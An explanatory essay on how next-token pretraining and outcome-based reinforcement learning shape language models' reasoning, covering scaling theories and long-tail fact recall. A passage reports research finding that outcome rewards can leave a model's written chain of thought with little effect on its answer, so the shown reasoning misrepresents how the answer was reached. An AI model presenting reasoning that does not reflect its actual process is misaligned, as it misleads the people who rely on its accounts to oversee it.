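# What next-token pretraining teaches a language model, and what reinforcement learning changes in its multi-step reasoning

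## What is being claimed, and what do the two kinds of training ask of a model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It processes text as tokens, which can be short words, parts of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. Training changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what the model has learned. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next token across a very large body of text. Developers now often add a different kind of stage, in which the model writes answers to problems, a program checks the final results, and training makes the answers that passed more likely.

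According to a common account, pretraining mainly improves what is frequent in the text, such as grammar and well-known facts, and leaves multi-step reasoning weakly formed. Reward-based training then repairs the reasoning. This account combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and separating them requires some detail about what each stage does. The example will be a small sum: if somebody has 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, how many animals is that?

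### Predicting the next token

At every position in a text, the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training then looks at the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, the loss, from the probability the model had given it. For a text of T tokens the loss is the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where x_t is the actual token at position t. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the right token costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

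Suppose the training text contains the sentence "3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese make 9 animals." It has roughly twelve tokens, including punctuation, and each counts equally in the average loss. The model lowers its loss by giving more probability to another bird after "2", to "animals" near the end, and to "9" as the total. Only the prediction of "9" involves arithmetic, and the model can improve even there without doing the addition, for instance by learning that sums of three small numbers usually fall between 5 and 12. If the writer had miscounted and written 10, training would have pushed the model towards 10, because the target is whatever the text contains.

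*General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper from the ICML 2025 machine-learning conference, now titled *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. It calls most internet text "passive data" because the text records the results of human reasoning and usually omits the steps. A page may state that 5 × 7 = 35 without spelling out (7+7) + (7+7) + 7. If the text does spell it out, the model is trained to predict the intermediate sums like any other tokens, and Han and colleagues expect it to have a better chance of learning the procedure. How much reasoning a model learns therefore depends on the text as well as the training objective.

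A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Developers can train it further with the same loss on chosen example answers, such as a teacher's worked solutions to a few thousand sums. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or distillation when a stronger model wrote the examples.

### Rewarding the result

Outcome-based reinforcement learning (outcome RL) replaces the text to be matched with a check. In the plainest version, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a correct result earns a positive reward and anything else earns zero. Training maximises the expected reward over answers that the model itself samples:

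$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[R(q,y)]$$

Here q is the question, y is a sampled answer, π_θ is the model with weights θ, and R is the result of the check. When the check is automatic, papers often call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The best-known public example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI. The researchers took a base model, sampled 16 answers to each question, and scored them by fixed rules. They compared mathematics answers with the known result and ran programs on a set of test cases. They gave an equally weighted second reward to answers that put the reasoning and the final result between prescribed markers, but did not otherwise constrain what the reasoning looked like. During training, the model's average first-try accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose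 from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Suppose five of 16 sampled answers to the farm sum end in 9. The update makes those five answers more likely relative to the rest, raising the probability of every token in them. An answer that adds 3 and 2 to get 5, then 5 and 4 to get 9, earns the same reward as one that makes two mistakes that cancel out. Writing "birds" or "animals" doesn't affect the score, though it did affect the next-token loss. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score the same, so comparing them gives the model nothing to learn from.

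R1-Zero, the model that produced those AIME figures, went straight from pretraining to outcome RL. For the better-known R1, DeepSeek-AI first trained the model on thousands of example solutions, then alternated reinforcement learning with SFT, and added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness late in the process. R1-Zero is therefore much better evidence of what outcome RL does. The company also distilled R1 into several smaller "reasoning models" by training them to imitate its outputs, so their results are evidence about imitation rather than outcome RL.

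### Steps on the page and steps in the network

A model can solve the farm sum in two ways. It can write out the steps before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, or it can produce "9" at once, in which case any adding happened inside the network. Latent reasoning means taking several steps inside the network without writing any of them down. Those steps don't have to resemble what a pupil does on paper. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of Anthropic's model Claude adding 36 and 59, in which part of the computation was a rough rule that a number around 40 plus a number around 50 comes to about 92.

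The written chain is not necessarily a transcript of the internal one. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether the written steps affect the answer. They cut a chain off after each token, forced the model to answer there, and measured how far the probability of its final answer differed from the probability after the full chain. Their score is the average difference over all the cuts. On the farm sum, a model would score zero if it were as sure of 9 before writing anything as it is at the end.

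Outcome RL improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, on a set of 40 puzzle-like tasks. But the score for how much the written reasoning affects the answer fell on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 it finished below 0.1, close to no effect. Where the written steps ended up both unimportant and too vague for a second model to follow, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the written steps reliably came to matter more. These are small models on tasks that may not need written reasoning, so the result may not apply to hard mathematics. It does show that a tidy chain of thought and a right answer are not proof of how the network reached that answer.

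Better evidence would come from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A representation is the way those activations encode information. A network represents the subtotal 5 in the farm sum if an observer could read the 5 off the activations and the later computation depends on it, so that changing the encoded 5 to a 6 would change the answer to 10.

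Representations can also be better or worse organised. Kumar and colleagues call a representation *unified* if the network holds each regularity once and reuses it, and *factored* if it keeps independent matters separate. The opposite is a *fractured* and *entangled* representation, in which several mechanisms do the same job and each is mixed up with things that should not affect it. A network with a unified representation of addition would treat chickens and pencils alike, but GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, apparently did not. Asked three times for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 each time. Asked three times about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. Kumar and colleagues take this as clear evidence of separate mechanisms for different objects. Three trials of one wording are weak evidence about a network's internal mechanisms, but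 they do show that success with pencils did not prove a general ability to add.

GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but we can't tell from its answers whether it uses a single mechanism for addition or has more separate tricks that now also cover problems about poultry.

Kumar and colleagues show that two networks can produce the same outputs while having little in common internally. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures by picking the ones they liked. Each picture was generated by a small network that turned a pixel's position into a colour, and one lineage produced a skull. The researchers trained a second network by gradient descent to reproduce that skull, which it did almost perfectly. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, while in the trained copy it is absent until the final layer. Varying a single well-chosen weight in the bred network opens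 the skull's mouth, but varying any one weight in the copy smears the picture. Since pixel positions are the only inputs these networks have, the picture is their whole behaviour, and no test of outputs could have told them apart.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives evidence that internal differences between networks with the same outputs matter once training continues. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained pairs of such networks on one part of their inputs, towards a variation and back again. The networks with unified representations lost much less of what they had computed on the untouched part. In one pair, which computed the absolute value of a number, the hand-built network stored the slope once, so a change learned on positive numbers could carry over correctly to negative ones. All of this evidence comes from tiny networks,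 some built by hand and others bred by people, and neither paper constructs a matched pair of language models. Logically, though, a language model could likewise give good answers and have bad internals.

### Four propositions

The common account can now be split into four claims:

1. Pretraining learns things in order of their frequency in the data.
2. Scaling pretraining up, with more weights, text and computation, improves only what is frequent.
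3. Pretraining leaves multi-step reasoning weakly formed.
4. Outcome RL improves the representations of reasoning.

None of these propositions implies the next. A model could learn frequent facts first and still learn the rare ones at a larger scale, which would make the first proposition true and the second false. Outcome RL could raise the share of farm sums that end in 9 without changing the mechanism the network uses to add. The fourth proposition would then be false even if every benchmark score improved.

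A user named PapersToAGI stated the fourth most directly, in a short post on the forum LessWrong from around April 2025. The user accepts that pretrained models form some abstractions and some model of the world, but argues that they still overfit, as unfamiliar tasks reveal. Outcome RL might fix this, according to the post, because many different chains of thought earn the same reward. A model therefore gains little from memorising any one of them, so training should strengthen the underlying concepts. As support, the user cites reasoning models' success on unfamiliar tasks. The user also makes the testable prediction that these models should make fewer false statements even when they write no reasoning first.

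The conjecture is attractive, but it rests on inferring a more coherent internal model from good performance on new tasks, and the two skulls show that this inference doesn't follow. The freedom cited in its favor also allows bad reasoning, because any chain that ends in 9 earns the reward.

Han and colleagues agree with the third proposition and are considerably less hopeful about the fourth. In their view next-token prediction leaves a model in a "local minimum" of reasoning, a state that small changes cannot improve, and later reinforcement learning cannot easily get it out. Their remedy is to use rewards from the start, on artificial tasks with few tokens, and to keep factual knowledge in a separate memory. They offer three kinds of evidence:

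- **Obscure programming languages.** They gave six models of 2024 the rules of two rarely used languages and asked for simple programs. Average accuracy was about 12% in one and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning, copied a five-character string correctly 95% of the time in the harder language, where no other model passed 9%. It managed 1% on sorting five elements.
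- **Go on a small board.** A program trained by rewards alone beat one that had first imitated strong human players and then trained on rewards, winning 66% of games. When a penalty held the second program closer to its imitation stage, the figure was 92%.
- **A vector quiz.** A small pretrained model scored 89% on unseen questions. Outcome RL took it to 93%, while SFT on bare answers followed by RL brought it down to 80%.

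The Go result depends heavily on the penalty, and Han and colleagues concede that without it, and with unlimited training, both programs could end up equally strong. The quiz is evidence against fine-tuning on answers without steps, but not against pretraining, since all the models in it were pretrained. The model o1 clearly beat its rivals, which is some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning comes too late to help, although o1 differs from the other models in more than its training rewards. Han and colleagues also raise the objections that reasoning and knowledge may be inseparable in practice and that skills from artificial tasks may not transfer to language. A model starting from random weights with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens would almost never produce an answer worth rewarding.

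The opposing view is that language models still owe most of their ability to imitation. Suppose a correct solution to the farm sum is 20 tokens long. A network choosing at random among 40,000 tokens would write it with a probability of about 1 in 2^306. If pretraining raises that to 1 in 1,000, and outcome RL then raises it to 9 in 10, pretraining has doubled the probability about 296 times and RL about 10 times. These figures are invented, and counting every acceptable wording would reduce pretraining's count, but the gap would remain large.

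Pretraining can also provide more information per token than reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that, for most of pretraining, a model can learn at most about 3 bits from each token of text. A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit for an entire answer, and R1-Zero's answers could be tens of thousands of tokens long.

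Supporters of this view also point to the language of the reasoning. A reward for correct results does nothing to keep a chain of thought readable, so if the chains still look like human writing, the reason is presumably imitation. R1-Zero fits this argument only in part, because its chains mixed English and Chinese and were often hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

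Counting bits is a flawed way to assign credit for reasoning, because most of what pretraining supplies concerns things like spelling, grammar and the names of birds, and a few bits about when to add and when to check could matter more. On the imitation view, going from one success in a thousand to nine in ten can still be a large practical gain, but it comes mostly from more reliable use of procedures that the base model already had. That explanation of the gain conflicts with the fourth proposition.

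## Why would next-token prediction learn frequent patterns first?

The next-token loss is an average over tokens, so a piece of knowledge counts in proportion to how often it helps. Suppose that knowing when to end a sentence with a question mark lowers the loss by 2 on one token in 1,000, and that knowing the capital of Burkina Faso lowers it by 2 on one token in 100 million. At these invented rates, the first lowers the average loss by 0.002 and the second by 0.00000002. Other things being equal, gradient descent pushes the weights 100,000 times harder towards learning when to use the question mark than towards learning the capital.

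This is the basic argument that pretraining learns patterns in order of frequency. Whether scaling up improves a network only on frequent patterns depends on what happens after it has learned them.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory of this to explain scaling laws. These are the observed regularities by which loss falls as a power law when networks get more weights or more data: every tenfold increase cuts the reducible part of the loss by the same proportion. The theory assumes that knowledge comes in discrete units, or quanta. A unit might be a fact or an algorithm, and a network either has it or lacks it. Well-trained networks acquire these skills in order of usefulness, and the frequencies with which text calls for them follow a power law of their own. The k-th most used skill matters for a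 share

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of all tokens. The number α is positive and sets how quickly the frequencies fall off, while ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1.

In the simplest version each token depends on one skill. Its loss is b while the network lacks the skill and a once the network has it. A network with the first n skills then has an average loss of

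$$L_n = a\sum_{k\le n}p_k + b\sum_{k>n}p_k = a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k \approx a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where the last step replaces the sum with an integral. The floor a stays whatever the network learns. The reducible part is proportional to how often the text calls for a skill that the network doesn't have, and it shrinks as n^-α.

Data or network size can limit n. A training set of D samples contains about D·p_k examples of skill k. If a network needs τ examples to learn any skill, the last one it learns satisfies D·p_n = τ, which gives

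$$n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

and a reducible loss proportional to D^(-α/(α+1)). If size is the limit instead, and each skill takes up C weights, a network with N weights holds N/C skills and its reducible loss goes as N^-α.

If α = 0.4, ten times the data multiplies the number of skills learned by 10^(1/1.4), or about 5.2, and the reducible loss by 5.2^-0.4, or about 0.52. A network that had learned 1,000 skills now learns about 5,200, and each of the 4,200 new ones is rarer than any of the original 1,000. The rarest new skill appears a tenth as often as the rarest original one, because the network needs τ examples to learn either skill and now has ten times the text.

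If the theory is right, a network learns skills in order of frequency, and once it has the common ones, further scaling can add only rarer ones. This progress might look like stagnation. With α = 0.4, the first 1,000 skills already cover about 95% of tokens, and the next 4,200 raise that to just over 97%. Learning those 4,200 would barely change the score on a test made up mostly of common material.

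*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to cases where text is scarce, and assumes that repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills. On that assumption, once a developer runs out of fresh text, even a larger network has no new rare skills to learn.

### Tests on parity and on Pythia

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data built to satisfy its assumptions. The network received a string of 100 bits and had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The task had 500 versions, each with its own three bits, and a marker in the input showed which version applied. The network had to learn from examples which bits mattered in each version. The frequencies of the versions followed the power law above, with α = 0.4.

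On each version, the loss stayed level and then dropped, and the drops came roughly in order from the most frequent version to the least. Averaged over all 500 versions, the loss followed a smooth curve close to a power law. Networks solved more versions when they were wider or had larger training sets, which ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. This *multitask sparse parity* experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but it can't show that language works this way. The tasks were independent and equally difficult, so almost nothing but frequency could determine the order in which they were learned.

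The evidence from real language models is much more mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for seven Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data at different sizes. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.083. The largest model broke the trend, and they left it out of the fit. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, as the theory predicts, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens *polygenic*, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that predicting each one draws on several skills. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might explain the same curves more simply, and that some of the sudden drops could be noise because they had only one training run per size.

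They also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory holds, group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the prediction but also with quite a few others.

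The value of α affects how much of the loss comes from rare skills. At α = 0.083, a model trained on ten times the data would learn about 8.4 times as many skills, but its reducible loss would fall by only 16%, because so much of the remaining loss would be spread over very rare skills.

### Syntax first, then facts

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of how models acquire facts, based on the equivalence between prediction and compression. If a model gives the actual next token a probability P, a compression program can store that token in about −log₂ P bits, so a lower loss means a shorter file. A compressor of limited size should first store the regularities that save the most space. Grammar comes first because every sentence uses it, followed by common facts and then rarer ones.

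In their Syntax-Knowledge model, a sentence arises in two steps: drawing a fact, then wording it with a syntactic pattern. The set of patterns has a fixed size, but the stock of facts keeps growing. Each new sentence either repeats a fact, with a probability that rises with its earlier mentions, or introduces a new one. This rich-get-richer process produces a few very common facts and a long tail. For an ideal learner, Pan and colleagues show that the loss above the unavoidable minimum is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

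$$\frac{A}{D^{1-\delta}}+\frac{B}{D}$$

where D is now the number of training sentences, A and B are constants for facts and syntax, and δ, between 0 and 1, governs how fast new facts turn up. The syntax term shrinks much faster. From the loss curves of models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, they infer that the frequency of facts falls with rank at an exponent between 1.35 and 1.5. At 1.4, ten times the data divides the syntax term by ten and leaves about 52% of the fact term, the same figure as in the example with α = 0.4, which assumed the same distribution. This tail is considerably thinner than the one that the Pythia exponent implies, so the two theories agree on the order of learning while their estimates disagree on how much lies far down the list.

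A network's size also sets a minimum frequency for the facts it learns. Pan and colleagues treat the network's capacity as a number of bits to divide among facts. Each additional bit assigned to a fact reduces the error on that fact by some factor, and this reduction is weighted by the fact's frequency. The best division assigns each bit where it reduces the weighted error most. Below a certain frequency, even a fact's first bit would reduce the weighted error more if assigned to a more common fact, so the network doesn't learn the rare fact at all.

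Experiments with facts about invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others, supported this. A network with 7.2 million weights consistently made up answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, no matter how many passes it made over the data. Larger networks learned rarer facts. When every person appeared equally often, increasing network size barely changed the loss until a critical size, where the loss fell sharply, so the gradual improvement depended on uneven frequencies.

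The number 508 is specific to that network and its data. In the quantization model, the threshold τ is a fixed number of examples, and a model with enough capacity learns any fact that reaches it. In Pan and colleagues' theory, the threshold depends on what else competes for that capacity, so a model could see a fact hundreds of times and still not learn it. In this sense small models learn only what is frequent, but the cut-off falls as models grow. Pan and colleagues also found this pattern on questions about real facts. They leave compositional reasoning to future work, so their theory can't settle whether pretraining forms multi-step reasoning weakly.

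### Scaling laws without an order of frequency

Other mechanisms can also produce a power law in the loss, which makes it weaker evidence for these theories. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trace the power law to how networks store features. A network of width m represents each token with m numbers, which allows at most m directions that don't overlap at all. The network can represent more than m features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, where activating one feature slightly activates others.

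They studied a small network that had to reconstruct 1,000 features through a layer of m numbers, with m between 10 and 100, and varied how much it used superposition. With little superposition, the network gave the most common features their own directions and ignored the rest. The loss then roughly equalled the total frequency of the ignored features, which matches the quantization result. With strong superposition, the network represented most or all features, with overlap between their directions. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m across a broad range of frequency distributions. The distribution affected this rate only when the frequencies were very uneven.

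Liu, Liu and Gore found the same geometry in four families of real language models, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. All were in strong superposition, and the loss fell with width at an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to 1. On this account, a wider network represents many things it already held, both rare and common, with less interference, rather than just learning the next few thousand skills on the list. This makes the claim that scaling improves only frequent patterns even harder to defend. However, the mapping to language is crude because it treats each token in the vocabulary as one feature. The theory also deals with width, not the order in which a network learns during training. In the small networks, frequent features still tended to get stronger representations.

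The effect of data also has rival explanations. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates the improvement from more text to two measurable properties of language. It also cites work by Barkeshli and colleagues that found power-law scaling even with data that contain no explicit power law, such as random walks on graphs. We therefore can't tell from a smooth scaling curve which skills a network learned or in what order.

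### When skills depend on one another

Even where frequency does set the order, a network may learn rare patterns sooner than the simple theory predicts. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the rare task would have taken ten times as long to learn. It took about twice as long, and the network made rapid progress on it only after learning the common task, a pattern they call the domino effect.

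How quickly a network learns a rare task depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, so it learns a rare task slowly throughout training. Some optimisers use only the direction of change for each weight. With these, the common task's gradient determines nearly all the directions until the network has learned that task. That gradient then vanishes, and the rare task gets full-size steps. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, behaves somewhere between these extremes. The time to reach the n-th skill grows as n in the idealised domino case and as n^1.4 in the quantization model with α = 0.4. The thousandth skill would therefore take 1,000 times as long as the first in the domino case, compared with about 16,000 times as long in the quantization model.

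Real scaling data give the domino account some support. The quantization model implies that loss should fall more slowly with data than with network size, so an exponent of 0.34 for size should go with about 0.25 for data. *Physics of Skill Learning* cites a reanalysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling study that found 0.34 for size and 0.37 for data. On multitask sparse parity, the best-performing versions of Adam gave results between the two theories' predictions. Both theories predict that common tasks are learned first, but rare tasks are learned sooner than their frequency alone would suggest.

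Dependence between skills can change the order itself. Learning x^8 is much easier for a network that can already square numbers, even if x^8 comes up more often than squaring does. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build this into the theory. In their approximation the time to acquire a skill q is

$$T_q(I) \propto \frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q}$$

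where p_q is the share of examples that need the skill, I is the set of skills the network already has, and κ_q(I) is how hard q is to learn given that set. Frequency decides the order only when difficulty is equal. In their parity tasks of matched difficulty, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80.

Minniti and colleagues then made some tasks build on others. The basic task was to compute a parity, and the composite task was to combine that result with a second parity. When the composite task appeared 1.1 times as often as the basic one, networks learned the basic task first. When it appeared five times as often, they mostly learned the composite task first, and their losses fitted a direct shortcut better than a solution built on the basic task. The tasks were the same in both cases, so the frequencies changed how the networks solved the composite task as well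 as when they learned it. If the same happens in language, text with many finished results and few of the simpler steps behind them could favour shortcuts over reusable procedures. This is a conjecture about language models, because the theory was tested on parity and on spelling out numbers in words.

Difficulty also affects the order of learning, independently of frequency. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) used an artificial task with several levels of difficulty and found that networks improved on the easier levels first, whether all levels were equally common or their frequencies followed a power law.

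The most direct evidence on order in actual pretraining comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026). *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* tested nine models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights on 91 small tasks, using copies saved during the first trillion tokens of training. Of the tasks, 38 combined simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models, even though their training data differed. Copying came first, followed by simple operations on words and finding facts in a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic came late. Models mostly learned the combined tasks after their components.

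Some of this order may come from the tests rather than from skills building on one another. If a model performs each of two steps correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the combination right 64% of the time. It would reach an 80% threshold on the steps before the combination even if learning one didn't help it learn the other. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) argues more generally that such sequences can combine the effects of learning, task dependencies and choices of measurement. The agreement between models also disappeared when Liu, Sun and colleagues defined success relative to each model's own best score. Arithmetic may therefore come late because it is rare, because it is difficult or because it requires earlier skills, and these results don't separate these explanations.

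### How often a fact appears and how often a procedure is used

The number of times a fact appears is a reasonable measure of how often the network can learn it, but a procedure should be counted every time text requires it, across all the problems it applies to. The common account tends to assume that multi-step reasoning belongs to the long tail because any particular problem is rare, without counting the other problems that use the same procedure.

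There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. Suppose a training text contains 8.1 million sums of such pairs, spread evenly. A network that memorised each sum separately would get ten examples of each, and a small network might never learn them, whereas a network that learned column addition could use all 8.1 million as examples of one skill. Michaud and colleagues make the same point about continuing "2534 + 7261 =", where memorising answers becomes very inefficient as the numbers grow. Minniti and colleagues expect language to contain a fairly small set of routines shared by a great many contexts, with specialised and individually rare skills built on top.

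The advantage depends on the network using the same mechanism for addition whatever is being added. If it adds pencils with one mechanism and chickens with another, as GPT-3's answers suggested it might, each mechanism is trained only on its own share of the examples, and addition is learned as if it were several rarer skills. Adding must also predict the text better than a rough guess at the total would.

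A multi-step word problem may need only common steps, but in an order that no training text contains. The quantization model treats skills as independent, so it can predict when a network will learn each step, but not whether the network can combine them once it has learned them all.

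## Does scaling improve only common facts?

If networks learn frequent patterns first, larger networks should learn more of the rare ones. This is easiest to test with isolated facts, because researchers can estimate how often a fact appears in the training text and then ask a model about it.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, made one of the first large counts of how many documents relate to a given fact. They used a program that recognises people, places and things to search 2.1 terabytes of text, most of it from the training sets of the models they tested. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This measure is rough. Of 300 matching documents they read, one per question, 33% contained enough information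 to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

Even so, the counts predicted accuracy well. BLOOM is a family of open models with 560 million to 176 billion weights. The largest answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues found that rare questions are not inherently harder than common ones. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the pretraining data, and so did models given the right paragraph along with the question.

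They also tested whether the documents caused the difference. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the text) and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but changed little on questions that had few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

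The paper's best-known result is an extrapolation from BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, which rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and found that matching human accuracy would take more than 10^18 weights, almost six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model had. The estimate is loose, since the figure in the paper's introduction is 10^15. Kandpal and colleagues didn't expect more text to help much either, because separately collected datasets covered largely the same facts.

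The line covers about two and a half orders of magnitude in model size, and the forecast extends it by almost seven more. The line did slope upwards, so recall of rare facts was improving with scale in 2023, but much too slowly to be useful.

### Model size and topic frequency together

The view that scaling mainly helps with common facts is still widespread. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write that improvements from scaling "tend to concentrate on high-frequency facts and linguistic patterns". They also cite work by Tirumala and colleagues in which larger models lost less long-tail knowledge.

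In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "Health" down to "School dropout prevention in rural areas". An automated service called SourceVerify checked the 8,913 references the models returned. A reference gained credit for each detail that matched a real publication and lost credit for each one that contradicted it. Smith and colleagues then multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance.

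For 16 models with known sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, they fitted

$$\text{quality}=\sigma(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where P is the number of weights in billions and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, climbs through the middle and flattens near 1. Going by the two coefficients, making a model ten times larger improves its references about as much as choosing a topic with 1,650 times as many publications.

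The formula is motivated by superposition: frequent mentions strengthen a fact's signal, and a larger network lowers the interference from other facts. The curve's implications are easier to see with numbers put in:

| Weights | Quality, topic with 1,000,000 works | Quality, topic with 100 works | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 100 billion | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1 trillion | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
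| 10 trillion | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.13 |

Which topic gains more from scaling depends on the size of the model. Between 10 billion and 100 billion weights, the common topic gains more than twice as much as the rare one, so someone comparing models in that range could reasonably conclude that scaling mostly helps with common topics. Between 1 trillion and 10 trillion, the rare topic gains over three times as much as the common one, which has almost nothing left to gain. The last two rows are extrapolated from the formula to sizes beyond those in the fit, not measured.

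The flattening is also partly due to the maximum score of 1, which common topics will approach first under any rising curve. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data are consistent with a sigmoid but don't rule out other curves.

The citation counts of correctly recalled papers are more direct evidence that larger models also get better at less famous ones. The median correct reference from Llama 3.1 had 2,419 citations in the version with 8 billion weights and 806 in the version with 405 billion. The same trend held across ten models from four families. If larger models only got better at famous papers, the median would have stayed high. The smallest Llama model gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same 1971 book with different years.

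Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.599). Size alone accounts for 42%, and frequency adds 18%. Smith and colleagues also report R² values of 0.74 to 0.94 within single model families, but two of the four families contributed only three models each, and a line can easily fit three points well.

There are several other reasons for caution:

- **Topic counts stand in for training frequency.** Nobody outside the companies knows how often these papers appear in the training text. A topic with more publications also has more separate facts to learn, as well as more repetition of each.
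- **The models chose their own references.** Asked for any ten papers, a model can offer the ones it knows best, so the score says little about the rest of the literature.
- **The study is observational.** Larger models may also have better training data, and the references are all in English and of one kind.
- **Smith co-founded SourceVerify.** The other authors ran the human check, in which the service never passed an invented reference but failed to confirm 17 real ones.

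The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on the second topic, although their rounded coefficients give closer to 33 trillion. Finding ten relevant papers among 32 would also be hard for most people. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between this model's scores and topic frequency was only 0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for all the models. The gap between common and rare topics had therefore nearly closed over most of the range, but it remained large for the rarest topics.

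### Seven tiers of obscurity

Fixed questions keep a model from selecting which facts it is tested on. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 of them, on topics such as the founding years of museums and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. The idea grew out of an informal test in which Li had for years asked new models about Hackergame, a student hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could confirm that the contest existed, but the challenges it listed were invented. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list 19 real ones.

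Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to tier 4, for example, if a Qwen model with 235 billion weights answers it correctly and one with 32 billion doesn't. Tier 7 holds questions that all six got wrong. Li dropped any question that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong.

Across 93 open models, the average score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The gains by tier, from the easiest to the most obscure, were about 7, 14, 28, 30, 22, 8 and 2 points. Most of the improvement was in the middle tiers, on facts too obscure for small models but known to large ones. Scores on the easiest questions had little room to rise, and few open models could answer the hardest.

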